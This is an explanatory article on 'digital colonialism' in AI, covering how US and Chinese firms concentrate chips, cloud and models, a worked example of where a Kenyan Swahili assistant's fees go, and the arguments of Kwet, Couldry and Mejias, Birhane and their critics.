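# Digital colonialism and AI: the Global South's dependence on American technology firms

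## Who supplies AI and what the Global South buys and sells

Digital colonialism is the claim that foreign control of digital technology reproduces the domination and extraction of colonial rule. Much of the current argument about it concerns artificial intelligence. A small number of companies, most of them American and most of the others Chinese, own the chips, data centres and models behind AI. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), while the United States and China control most of the infrastructure. Countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America are mostly buyers of chatbot subscriptions, cloud services and access to models owned by others. Besides paying for these, they supply data, labour, skilled people and minerals. Scholars and politicians disagree about whether "colonialism" is the right word for this trade.

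### Which countries count as the Global South

The Global South means the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, which differ widely. The term is only loosely geographical, since it excludes Australia but includes Mongolia, and the countries it covers change over time. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, counted South Korea as a developing country until 2021.

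AI strains the category in at least three places. India has a colonial past and a low average income, which puts it squarely inside. It also has a large software industry, and Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, group it with Japan and the United Kingdom as a "stack builder", a country that leads in several parts of the AI business without leading in all of them. (They write for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, two think tanks that both take donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.)

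The Gulf states fit the label "Global South" poorly in a different way. The United Arab Emirates was under British protection until 1971 and is now richer per head than much of Europe. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the UAE and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed government spending on national AI projects. Under a 2025 agreement with Washington, the UAE was expected to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). The UAE also depends on American technology, but it can pay for it on a scale that Kenya or Bolivia cannot.

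The developing countries' bloc at the United Nations calls itself the Group of 77 and China, and Chinese diplomats speak of their country as part of the South. But China is also the world's second-largest supplier of AI, so a ministry in Nairobi that switches from an American model to a Chinese one still depends on a foreign supplier.

### The layers of the AI stack

"AI stack" is policy writers' term for the layers an AI service depends on. Lists differ in how many layers they include. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. Five layers cover most of what a buyer deals with: chips, data centres and cloud, models, data, and applications.

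**Chips.** Training and running an AI model both take an enormous number of multiplications, and specialised chips do many of these at once. The processing power they provide is called compute. One such chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* finds that Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips behind more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon design much of the rest. One manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading chips, according to the same report.

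A new chip company would need a design team, software that programmers already know how to use, a supply of fast memory and production capacity at TSMC. Huawei is the closest test of how hard this is, because it has a huge home market and state support. Even so, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates its 2026 output at under 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in compute, and projects a share of around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei gets no foreign memory. The test is imperfect because American export controls (government rules that forbid or license the supply of a technology to foreigners) keep Huawei from the best tools and parts. A chip company in Brazil would not face the same bans, but it would have to meet the other requirements with less money.

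**Data centres and cloud.** Few users own chips. They rent time on chips in data centres, a business called the cloud. The largest providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of the world market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Together the three American companies held 61 percent, down from 62 percent a year earlier. Oracle and China's Alibaba followed with 4 percent each.

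To enter this layer, a company needs land, steady electricity, fast network links, chips and enough capital to wait years for its money back. A country can host the layer more easily than own it. Liu and Turobov separate the two by recording where firms have their headquarters and where the work takes place. Vietnamese firms hold one position in the supply chain, while Vietnamese territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Swiss firms hold nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link by itself shows that a government has control.

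**Models.** A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which many applications run, and the most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. Their owners sell access to them mainly through an API, a paid online connection that lets an application send requests and receive the model's output while the model stays on the owner's servers. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which 45 were released this way. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines.

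Building a frontier model takes vast compute, a very large body of text and a few hundred people with rare skills. Adapting an existing model takes much less. A university group can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of Yoruba text, for example.

**Data.** Models learn from web pages, books, computer code and, increasingly, examples that people write or grade for training. No company dominates this layer the way Nvidia and TSMC dominate theirs. American companies hold a great deal of data because billions of people write, search and upload on their services. The leading developers no longer disclose the size of their training sets. This is also the layer where a newcomer in the Global South may have something the largest companies lack. A good archive of recorded Swahili or Quechua speech is valuable because so little of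 either language is online.

**Applications.** The top layer consists of products people use directly, such as a tutor, a crop adviser or a bank's help line. It is the cheapest layer to enter, requiring a few programmers, a credit card for the API and some knowledge of what customers want. Most AI companies in the Global South work here. They are also the most exposed to lock-in, in which the cost of switching suppliers keeps a customer in place, because they must rework every instruction, test and database written for one model or cloud to use another.

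### How concentrated the supply is

The most repeated figure is that the United States and China hold 90 percent of the compute behind frontier AI. CNAS still opens its 2026 index with it. It comes from a May 2025 Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters and China had 15 percent. Epoch AI's sample covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of that performance.

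A newer estimate, based on broader evidence, comes from Epoch AI, which used customs records in October 2026 to work out where AI chips had gone since 2022. It found 72 percent of the compute in the United States and about 10 percent in China. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but its chips are weaker. Africa, Latin America and South Asia share the remaining 18 percent or so of compute with the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf. The American share is growing and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news story on the same data.

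The figures for China are somewhat uncertain throughout. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their estimates for China as lower bounds because the country discloses little, and Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's compute.

The imbalance is starker when AI compute is counted by owner instead of by location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It puts Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips, which is less than the share of any one leading American hyperscaler.

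Notable AI models also come from a few places. Stanford HAI counted 50 from American institutions in 2025, 30 from Chinese ones, 5 from South Korean ones, and one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. The list favours models that set records, are well known or are widely cited, so it would probably leave out a modest model for Amharic and is weak evidence of whether such models exist.

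American models lead the quality rankings, but the size of their lead varies. Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote, had Google's models in the first three places and Meta's in fourth for the week to 22 November 2026. The best Chinese model was 22nd, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). It trailed the leader by 39 points on a chess-style scale, which means that voters would prefer the leader about 56 times in 100. Many people could hardly tell the two apart in an ordinary chat. The gap is wider on tests of harder tasks. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and the best model from an open-weight developer, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46.

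### Why scale concentrates the business

A developer pays for training once, before it has any customers, and then pays a much smaller sum to serve each user. If training costs *F* and serving each of *n* users costs *c* a year, the average cost per user in the first year is *F/n + c*. In a hypothetical case where training costs $1 billion and serving each user costs $5 a year, a company with 200 million users spends $10 on each in the first year, while a company with 2 million users spends $505 on each for the same model. The smaller company has to charge more, sell something different, or find somebody to cover the loss.

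The fixed cost is also rising. Egan reprints a projection that the cost of one frontier model will increase from about $50 million to about $50 billion by the early 2030s. Firms use revenue from their users to buy chips for the next model, so size is an advantage even among strong firms. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

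Chip shortages add to this, because they give manufacturers a strong reason to favor customers who order in bulk and pay ahead. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). To keep its share of new compute, a country must therefore buy two and a half times as much each year as the year before, and more than six times as much after two years. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide AI capital spending is now close to a trillion dollars a year.

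But better methods halve the compute needed to train a model of any given ability about every eight months, Egan writes, so after two years it takes an eighth as much. This lets many more companies train models that match earlier frontier models, and open-weight releases make such models available to nearly everyone. These models are good enough for a clinic's appointment line, but probably not for a software firm competing with foreign rivals.

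### A Swahili assistant, shilling by shilling

Suppose a company in Nairobi sells shopkeepers a Swahili assistant that answers questions about stock, prices and tax forms, and runs on an American model through its API. Every number in this example is illustrative except the price of the model. A customer pays 580 Kenyan shillings a month, and the exchange rate is 130 shillings to the dollar.

Providers charge for AI models by the token, a fragment of a word. *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* (Blake, 2026) lists that model at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If each exchange sends 1,000 tokens (the question, the company's standing instructions and the conversation so far) and returns 250, the input costs 0.4 cents and the output 0.5 cents, or about 1.17 shillings in total. A shopkeeper who asks 200 questions a month would then cost the company about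 234 shillings in model fees.

The other deductions are 80 shillings for value-added tax at 16 percent, 10 for the mobile-money operator and 36 for an American cloud company that hosts the application. The Nairobi company keeps 220 for salaries, rent, marketing, its own taxes and any profit.

If the model company spends half of the 234 shillings, 117, on renting compute from a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler spends 60 of the 117 on chips and 25 on power, buildings and networks, and keeps 32. Of the 60 for chips, Nvidia keeps 44 and pays 16 to its manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea.

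| Who ends up with the money | Shillings |
|---|---|
| Nairobi company | 220 |
| Kenyan government (value-added tax) | 80 |
| Mobile-money operator | 10 |
| Model company | 117 |
| Cloud company that hosts the application | 36 |
| Cloud company that runs the model | 32 |
| Power, buildings and networks for the model | 25 |
| Nvidia | 44 |
| Chip and memory manufacturers | 16 |
| **Total** | **580** |

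So 310 shillings stay in Kenya at first and 270 go abroad. If the model company owns its data centres and designs its own chips, as Google does, several of the foreign rows combine into one.

How the split changes with usage and the exchange rate matters more than the total. Customers pay a flat fee, but the model's supplier charges by use. A shopkeeper who asks 400 questions instead of 200 adds 234 shillings of cost, which turns the company's 220-shilling share into a 14-shilling loss. Customers also pay in shillings, while the suppliers charge in dollars. If the dollar rises by a tenth, the foreign bills rise from 270 to 297 shillings, and the difference comes out of the company's share.

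A sensible founder, though, would not use one of the most expensive models for every question about opening hours. With a model at a tenth of the price, the fee drops to about 23 shillings and the company keeps roughly 431. Far more of the money stays, but the company is almost as dependent as before, since the cheaper model is probably foreign too. The split also covers only payments, not the assistant's value to a shopkeeper who no longer pays someone to fill in the tax forms, which could be larger than everything in the table.

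### What flows the other way

People in the Global South supply **data** when they write posts, upload photographs and talk to chatbots, and some of it becomes training material. Paid API contracts commonly rule out training on a customer's data, while free consumer services more often allow it. The Nairobi company's shopkeepers may therefore give away less data than people who use a free chatbot.

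**Data work** is the paid labelling, rating and moderation of content used to train or check AI systems. Workers in countries including Kenya, India and the Philippines outline objects in images, grade a model's answers, and read violent or sexual text to help train filters that detect it. Most work for contractors hired by AI companies.

**Talent** also leaves the Global South. Students go abroad for doctorates, and engineers take jobs with American companies, some of them remotely. According to Stanford HAI, the United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. Those figures cover migrants from all countries and do not show how the Global South's share has changed.

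The AI supply chain starts with **minerals**. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which is used in batteries, including the backup batteries of data centres. Chile is the largest producer of copper, and Indonesia of nickel. Tanner and colleagues rank Indonesia and South Africa as leaders in physical inputs to AI. In the Nairobi example, any money that reaches a mine comes out of the manufacturers' 16 shillings and the 25 for power and buildings. Much of this trade does not pass through America. Chinese companies own many of the Congolese mines and refine most of the cobalt, and China holds about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*.

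## The argument that this is a new colonialism

Writers who speak of digital colonialism argue that owning AI technology lets foreign companies do much of what colonial powers did: carry off wealth, settle questions that belong to a country's own government, and persuade people there that the arrangement is simply progress. They see military force as only one of several methods of colonial rule. Their claim goes beyond poor countries buying AI from rich ones, since countries often trade on unequal terms without anyone calling it colonialism. Swiss companies, for example, rent servers from Amazon, and nobody thinks of Switzerland as an American colony.

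### From American television to Free Basics

The idea is older than the internet. In *Mass Communications and American Empire* (1969), Herbert Schiller, an American economist who studied the media, described how the United States came to dominate broadcasting and satellites after the Second World War. American networks sold programmes abroad and bought into foreign stations, and the Defense Department was among the largest customers for the underlying electronics. American officials defended this as the free flow of information. Schiller replied that a free flow between very unequal producers runs mostly one way. He argued that countries importing the transmitters and serials also imported the advertising that paid for them, and with it ideas about how people ought to live.

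In the same years a group of mostly Latin American economists and sociologists worked out dependency theory, an account of why poor countries stayed poor while trading with rich ones. They divided the world economy into a centre, or metropole, which makes advanced goods, and a periphery, which sells raw materials. In 1950 the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch and the German-born British economist Hans Singer had each argued that raw materials lose value against manufactured goods over time. As people grow richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on machines. Workers in the centre also turn productivity gains into higher wages, while in the periphery, where many people compete for each job, the gains go to foreign buyers as lower prices. If a tractor costs as much as 10 tonnes of cocoa in one decade and 15 tonnes in a later one, the cocoa country has to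 export 50% more cocoa to buy the same tractor.

Andre Gunder Frank, a German-American economist, went further and argued that this trade created the poverty of the periphery. Others stressed that local elites profited from the trade and had no reason to end it. South Korea and Taiwan are a serious problem for the strong versions of the theory because both are former Japanese colonies that grew rich by exporting to the centre, and their factories now make the memory and processors in AI chips. Fernando Henrique Cardoso, later president of Brazil, and the Chilean sociologist Enzo Faletto proposed a milder version in which factories can spread through a dependent country while foreigners keep the technology. This version applies fairly well to AI, since a country may have hundreds of companies building applications and own nothing in the layers of technology beneath them.

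Governments took up these ideas in the 1970s. *Digital Bandung*, in The Ideas Letter, recounts that Latin American countries were prominent in calling for a New International Information Order to end the industrial North's control of telegraph wires, submarine cables, news services and television. The campaign failed. Much of the argument had taken place at UNESCO, which the United States left at the end of 1984.

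The language of colonialism returned to debates about technology in the 2010s, when Facebook offered phone users in poorer countries Free Basics, a service that gave free access to Facebook and a small set of other sites it had approved. India's telecoms regulator stopped the service in 2016 after a long public campaign. Marc Andreessen, a Facebook director, then complained on Twitter that anti-colonialism had been an economic catastrophe for Indians, and apologised the next day. *An intellectual history of digital colonialism* (Nothias, 2025) largely credits digital rights activists in the Global South with developing the idea over the past decade. Their work and the older precedents help to explain why scholars in law, sociology and computer science arrived at similar theories at about the same time.

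### Kwet's argument and the South African schools

The sociologist Michael Kwet worked out one of the fullest versions of this argument while studying how South Africa was bringing computers into its schools. *Digital colonialism*, Kwet's 2019 article in the journal *Race & Class*, summarizes the argument, and Kwet's dissertation, *Digital Colonialism* (2019), presents it at length with the evidence.

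Colonial governments in Africa ran railways from the interior straight to the ports and military stations and did little to connect African towns with one another, so the network served the export trade regardless of who used it. Kwet thinks software, hardware and internet connections work the same way, because their designers decide in advance what users can do. He cites the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's observation that computer code regulates behaviour much as law does, and adds that countries using foreign code are therefore partly governed by foreign rules. He contrasts this with free software, which anyone may study, change and share. Cloud services remove even that freedom, since the program runs on the company's computers rather than the user's. An AI model offered through an API fits this description closely, since a company in Nairobi can sell the model's answers but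 cannot inspect or alter the model.

Companies use this control first to make money. They collect what Kwet calls rent, meaning payment for access to something they own, and they collect data on everyone who uses it. Uber, which arrived in Johannesburg in 2013, kept 25 percent of each fare. By 2017 Google was taking about 70 percent of South Africa's online advertising revenue and social networks another 12 percent, while South African media received 8 percent.

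Kwet concedes that economists have studied these effects too little. He relies on press reports and one academic study of small wood and tourism businesses in South Africa and Tanzania, which found that digital tools had mainly helped foreign-owned firms. He also uses Uber as an example, but cites an estimate that the company recovered about 41 percent of its costs while investors covered the rest. If so, foreign capital was subsidising the rides, and Uber would take more money out of the city than it brought in only after driving out its rivals and raising its prices, as Kwet expects.

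Data also helps the dominant firms stay ahead, because more users produce more data, more data improves AI, and better AI attracts more users. Google has its users' searches and Amazon has its customers' purchases, so a newcomer cannot simply buy the same data. Kwet saw little reason to think that the Global South would produce competitors. Chatbots only partly support this argument. They learned mostly from text that anyone could collect from the web, and in early 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no large base of users to learn from, came close to the best American models. The price of compute seems to be a higher barrier than the lack of user data.

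The same ownership also brings political power. Facebook's programme brought more than 100 million people in over 60 countries onto a version of the internet that Facebook had selected. Google and Facebook rank the news and decide who may speak on their services. American and British intelligence agencies also use the companies' reach. Kwet describes the National Security Agency's collection of data from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and others, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. He also describes British spying on South African delegates to G20 meetings and on the Legal Resources Centre, a South African human rights clinic. The spying is the part of Kwet's evidence closest to imperialism in the ordinary sense, because states are doing it.

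The last step is what Kwet calls tech hegemony, the power to shape how people think technology must be. His example is the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a slogan of Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, for a coming wave of AI, automation and connected devices. Kwet found that South African politicians and journalists could hardly discuss technology without it. *Digital Colonialism and Infrastructure-as-Debt* (Kwet, 2022) calls such teachings "neomissionary doctrines". People who believe that modern technology has to mean centralised clouds and constant tracking will not ask for anything else, so ministers choose dependence voluntarily. This is probably the hardest step to test, because an outside observer cannot tell a minister who buys American software after a careful comparison from one who has never imagined an alternative.

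Kwet sees all of this at once in South Africa's schools. In October 2015 President Jacob Zuma launched Operation Phakisa Education, a plan to bring digital technology quickly into every public school. Kwet read the policy papers, interviewed officials and outside experts, and concluded that American companies were supplying both the products and the idea of what a digital school is. Microsoft had offered its software to all South African schools at no charge in 2002. President Thabo Mbeki accepted, although his government said it was committed to free software, and by 2004 about 6,000 schools had Microsoft's programs.

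By the time of Kwet's later essay, also titled *Digital colonialism*, Microsoft held contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments. The Michael and Susan Dell Foundation offered provinces a system that records pupils' grades, attendance and "social issues". Microsoft had also proposed tracking pupils into adulthood, if they kept their accounts, so that the government could study how education affects employment. Kwet thinks schools matter so much to these companies because children who learn on a firm's software grow up to be its customers, and some become programmers who write for it.

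In South Africa the link with the past is unusually direct. The apartheid government used IBM's punched-card machines to classify the whole population by race, and it tried, cruelly and with limited success, to track every African through a pass book. A dashboard that follows each pupil and teacher has associations there that it would not have in Denmark. This history makes the case powerful but unrepresentative, since few countries have such a record. Interviews and policy papers can show what officials planned and believed, but not whether pupils learned less or whether the state ended up paying more than it otherwise would have. Free Microsoft licences were presumably worth something to schools with no money, though Kwet, who wants free software in the classroom, would point out that free software also costs nothing.

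Kwet is also firm that the coloniser is American. He reports that among the world's 2,000 largest listed companies, American firms took 76 percent of the profits in software and IT services and Chinese firms took 10 percent. Most Chinese technology companies were strong mainly at home, with exceptions such as Huawei's 5G equipment and TikTok. Kwet wrote this in 2021, before Chinese open-weight models had spread abroad.

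### Couldry and Mejias on data as the new land

Nick Couldry, a media sociologist at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, of the State University of New York at Oswego, argue that turning human life into data for profit is itself the colonial appropriation, whoever owns the cables. Kwet treats data as one of several things that the owners of technology take. Couldry and Mejias proposed their idea in *Data colonialism* (2018) and expanded it in a book, *The Costs of Connection* (2019). The 2018 article has more than 2,000 citations on Google Scholar and Kwet's has more than 1,000, according to an essay in The Ideas Letter that is otherwise critical of the imperial vocabulary.

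Couldry and Mejias mean "colonialism" literally, whereas Jim Thatcher and colleagues, who introduced the term "data colonialism" in 2016, offered it as a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias draw on historians such as Sven Beckert, who argue that plantations and slavery were central to early industrial capitalism because they supplied its cotton and many of its management methods. European empires seized land first, and an economy nobody had foreseen grew out of it. Couldry and Mejias suspect that the seizure of data is at the same early stage.

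Couldry and Mejias compare the terms of service that people accept with one click to the *Requerimiento*, a text that Spanish conquerors read to indigenous people in a language the listeners did not understand. It ordered them to accept Spanish rule and the Catholic Church or face enslavement.

This kind of colonialism exists wherever people live. A commuter in Ohio whose phone transmits her movements loses the same thing as one in Lagos, although the consequences are worse where older colonial damage remains. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, describe a system with two poles, China and the West. They object that Kwet's account could be read as describing ordinary "surveillance capitalism" in a neo-colonial setting. The American scholar Shoshana Zuboff uses that term for profiting from watching and predicting behaviour.

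If Kenya replaced every American app with a Kenyan one that gathered the same data, digital colonialism as Kwet describes it would shrink a great deal, but data colonialism would hardly shrink at all. Kwet, who argues from anarchist theory, would still have other complaints about the Kenyan owners.

Couldry and Mejias admit that much has changed since the empires. Data colonialism involves less physical violence and may disrupt daily life less. But they argue that a few people still claim the world's resources and present that claim as universal reason. They take this idea from Aníbal Quijano, a Peruvian sociologist, who used the word "coloniality" for the ranking of peoples and their knowledge that outlived colonial government. The theory's breadth is also a weakness, however. If colonialism needs neither territory nor foreign rule nor much violence, then Americans can colonise other Americans,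 and critics of the term doubt that it still refers to anything distinct.

### Birhane on Africa, and a critique from inside DeepMind

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian cognitive scientist, applies the argument to AI in Africa. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) she contrasts the old colonialism, which governments carried out by force, with a new one that companies carry out by selling "AI-driven solutions" to social problems. One of her examples is Facebook's project to map where Africans live by using image-recognition software on satellite images. Facebook presented the project as help for aid agencies, but Birhane saw a company making itself the authority on Africa's population, as colonial surveyors once did. She saw the same attitude in talk of people as data to be mined.

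Her central charge is that Western systems fit African problems badly and also crowd out African products. A product that works badly can still crowd out others if the people who choose it are not the ones who live with it. A ministry or an aid donor, for example, may buy a system to score welfare claims without giving the claimants a say. A free product can also win against a better local one that has to charge.

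Part of this criticism comes from inside the industry. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac were working at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when they wrote *Decolonial AI* (2020) with Marie-Therese Png of Oxford. The paper uses coloniality to anticipate harm, since anyone who knows which people earlier experiments harmed can guess whom the next ones will harm. It examines five areas: automated decisions by police and welfare offices, poorly paid data work, the testing of unfinished systems, the writing of AI rules, and development aid.

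The most concrete case Mohamed and colleagues give is companies testing products where the law is weak, a practice known as ethics dumping. According to them, the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its methods on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in America and Britain. Nigeria fits this account, but Kenya fits less well because the company had already worked on the 2016 American election. They also include the New Zealand government's use of predictive software in child welfare, which at first targeted Māori families. No foreign party was in charge there, so the wrong, if they are right, lies in a settler state treating an indigenous people as it had before.

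Mohamed and colleagues cite a review of AI ethics guidelines that found Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America under-represented among the places that had written them. They also note that India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit because, in those countries' view, it did not reflect their interests. However, they warn that dividing the world into metropoles and peripheries can reduce real lives to "the West and the rest".

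### Five premises and what each would predict

These writers disagree about who the coloniser is, but five premises recur in their work. In the strongest form of the argument, the premises support one another. Foreign control allows extraction, the proceeds pay for further control, imposed ideas keep people from objecting, governments lose the power to intervene, and colonial history explains who holds control and who is subject to it. Each premise also has its own consequences that researchers can look for.

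The claim of foreign control is that companies abroad own parts of the AI stack that a country cannot do without. If it is true, even a determined government with money would fail to replace those suppliers within a few years, and the owners could raise prices or withdraw service without permission. If the country could easily switch among many suppliers, that would be evidence against the claim.

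Extraction means that more value leaves a country than comes back because foreign firms have control. Payments to foreign suppliers, like those in the Swahili assistant example, cannot show by themselves whether this is happening. Stronger signs would be prices far above cost, data that companies take without giving anything in return, wages that stay low because workers have nobody else to work for, and a local share of income that falls as use grows.

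Another part of the argument is loss of self-rule. Evidence for it would include companies getting their way when their terms conflict with local law, and US government decisions taking effect in Indonesia although nobody there voted on them. A foreign company changing its product because a Brazilian regulator told it to would be evidence against it.

If imported AI imposes foreign ways of knowing, it should work worse in local languages and misjudge local lives, because its makers built their own assumptions into it. Researchers can measure these effects, but it is harder to show that officials have begun to describe their country's problems in a vendor's terms, or that they would have described them better without the vendor.

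Continuity with colonial history makes "colonialism" a more apt word than "monopoly". Such continuity implies that dependence and harm should follow colonial patterns. Uganda, a British protectorate until 1962, should be worse off in its dealings with AI companies than Ethiopia, which is about as poor but was under European rule for only five years, by Italy. Data work should follow old ties of language and empire. Denmark, which rents computing from the same American cloud companies, should fare better than Uganda for reasons beyond its wealth. That last comparison is difficult because colonial rule is part of the reason some countries are rich.

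The writers rely on these premises to different degrees. Kwet's argument requires foreign control, but Couldry and Mejias's does not. Mohamed and colleagues rely most on continuity and least on who owns the machines. Suppose a university in Kampala downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. It pays no fee for the model and sends nobody its data, so most of what Kwet objects to is gone, apart from the foreign chips. Birhane's worry about foreign assumptions remains, because the model still contains them. Couldry and Mejias's argument applies only if the university turns its students' lives into something to sell.

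### "Colonisation by data" at the United Nations

Politicians have also taken up the language of colonialism. "This is colonisation by data. It does not arrive with ships and flags," Philip Davis, prime minister of the Bahamas, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to the Indian news agency IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026). The Bahamas was a British colony until 1973. Davis called data the newest raw material and said digital platforms could take information from developing societies and give them back versions of their own identities that others had shaped. He was describing both extraction and imposed ways of knowing. He sounds closer to Couldry and Mejias than to Kwet, since in the remarks IANS reports he blamed platforms and named no country.

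Tonga's representatives asked for control over national data and warned that the Pacific's data, biodiversity and traditional knowledge might be used to develop other people's technology with little benefit to the islands. Philip J. Pierre, prime minister of Saint Lucia, feared a hierarchy in which a few corporations and powerful states ran the systems that everyone else used. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, raised a similar concern about the concentration of data, computing capacity and algorithms, but did not mention colonialism.

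Other governments worried more about getting too little AI. Tarique Rahman, prime minister of Bangladesh, did not want the digital divide to become an AI divide, and his country asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Hussain Mohamed Latheef, vice-president of the Maldives, thought AI could help small states overcome distance and small size, although he too warned against new forms of dependence. A government can consistently want both a fairer share and more control, as poorer countries did in the 1970s, but the two aims lead to different judgements of the same event. A cheap American chatbot in every Bangladeshi school would bring Rahman closer to what he asked for, while Kwet would see it as a repeat of Microsoft's 2002 gift.

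## The objection that dependence is not colonialism

Many critics of the term "digital colonialism" agree with Kwet, Birhane and the others about most of the facts, including that a few foreign companies own the machines, that data and money flow towards those companies, and that governments in the Global South find them hard to refuse. But they doubt that "colonialism" is the right name for this. The name matters partly because it suggests a remedy, such as independence from a colonial power or a competition authority to deal with a monopoly.

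Writers also mean different things by the term. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, in *Colonialismo digital* (2026), searched ten academic databases and found 51 texts that treat the subject seriously. Some draw a parallel between colonists seizing land and companies collecting data. Others describe a new stage of empire in which technology companies have taken over from states. The rest trace how the countries that Europe once ruled remain subordinate, now through digital technology. *Colonialismo digital* recommends keeping the name "digital colonialism" only for the third group, and calling the first "data extractivism" and the second "digital coloniality". "Digital coloniality" is an odd name for the second group, since coloniality is the legacy of colonial rule, which the third group studies.

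They also reproduce the definition from Nothias's intellectual history of the idea, in which a handful of companies operate worldwide through digital technology and extract profits, data, labour and natural resources. In this definition, the companies also keep people dependent on their products, reproduce or create forms of violence, and impose their own norms in the name of progress and benevolent aid. The definition does not mention territory, settlers or foreign government.

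### Conquest, settlers and forced labour

Segura and Waisbord (2019) argue in *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship* that "colonialism is unthinkable without violence", meaning taking over lands and peoples by physical force. They say data companies use devious methods but have no standing armies or slavery behind them. They think Couldry and Mejias go too far in comparing terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, because religious conquest and enslavement were central to Spanish rule, while a website's terms follow ordinary legal practice. The historian Quinn Slobodian adds in The Ideas Letter that people living under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most of us need someone to tell us that an app is harvesting our data.

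Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial methods always varied. As colonial relations developed, law and "scientific" record-keeping took over work that soldiers had done, so the absence of soldiers today does not prove that dependence is not colonialism. They are right about how empires were run from day to day, but colonial governments could still use soldiers when they needed to. When an uprising broke out in Kenya in 1952, Britain declared an emergency and detained tens of thousands of people without trial. A company can lobby, sue or leave a country, but it cannot send in troops. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India in 2016 after the country's regulator ruled against it.

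Historians call domination without annexation "informal empire". In 1953 John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued that Victorian Britain preferred to exert control through trade and finance, and annexed territory mainly where that failed. British investors owned most of Argentina's railways, yet Britain never governed Argentina. Critics of the technology companies can fairly cite this precedent, although it supports the word "imperialism" better than "colonialism".

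Digital dependence also lacks settlement. Veracini and Weaver-Hightower (2023), who study settler colonialism, ask in *‘New’ Media* whether anyone can colonise a "space that is not actually space". The usual answer is that the internet needs mines, cables, data centres and waste dumps, all of which occupy somebody's land. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo find physical violence and forced labour along this supply chain. That evidence is serious, but it does not clearly show that Silicon Valley is responsible, since Chinese companies own many of the Congolese cobalt mines.

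A more direct reply is that American companies are supplying an army that occupies territory, much as IBM supplied the apartheid government. Paijens (2026), in *Digital Colonialism; How U.S.' Big Tech interfere in the Colonization of Palestinians*, a bachelor's thesis that relies on press and NGO reports, describes Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government and military. Reporters also found that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI services about 200 times as much as before October 2023. But the occupying power is Israel, and the contract does not make ordinary sales of cloud and AI services in Nairobi or Lima a form of occupation.

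### Customers who choose to depend

Nobody forced the Nairobi company with the Swahili assistant to use an American model, and it presumably compared prices. Slobodian complains that writers on data colonialism also leave out pleasure, since people enjoy the videos and the saved trips to the shops and may not want anyone to liberate them.

However, empires have often involved consent. Slobodian's own account of the old empires stresses that they traded, offered goods that local people wanted, and ruled through local intermediaries because that was cheap. If colonised people also bought things willingly, willing purchases today do little to show that a relationship is not colonial. A better test is what happens when the buyer changes its mind. India could reject Free Basics, but its market was far too large for Facebook to abandon, and Togo would have had less bargaining power.

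Sensible choices can also produce a result that few of the people making them wanted. Suppose 1,000 companies in one country each rent a foreign cloud because it is 20 percent cheaper than the local one. The local provider could match the price if it had 600 customers, but it has 30, and no company wants to move first. The country becomes dependent although nobody coerced anyone. Economists call this a coordination failure, and it could happen in Denmark as easily as in Ghana.

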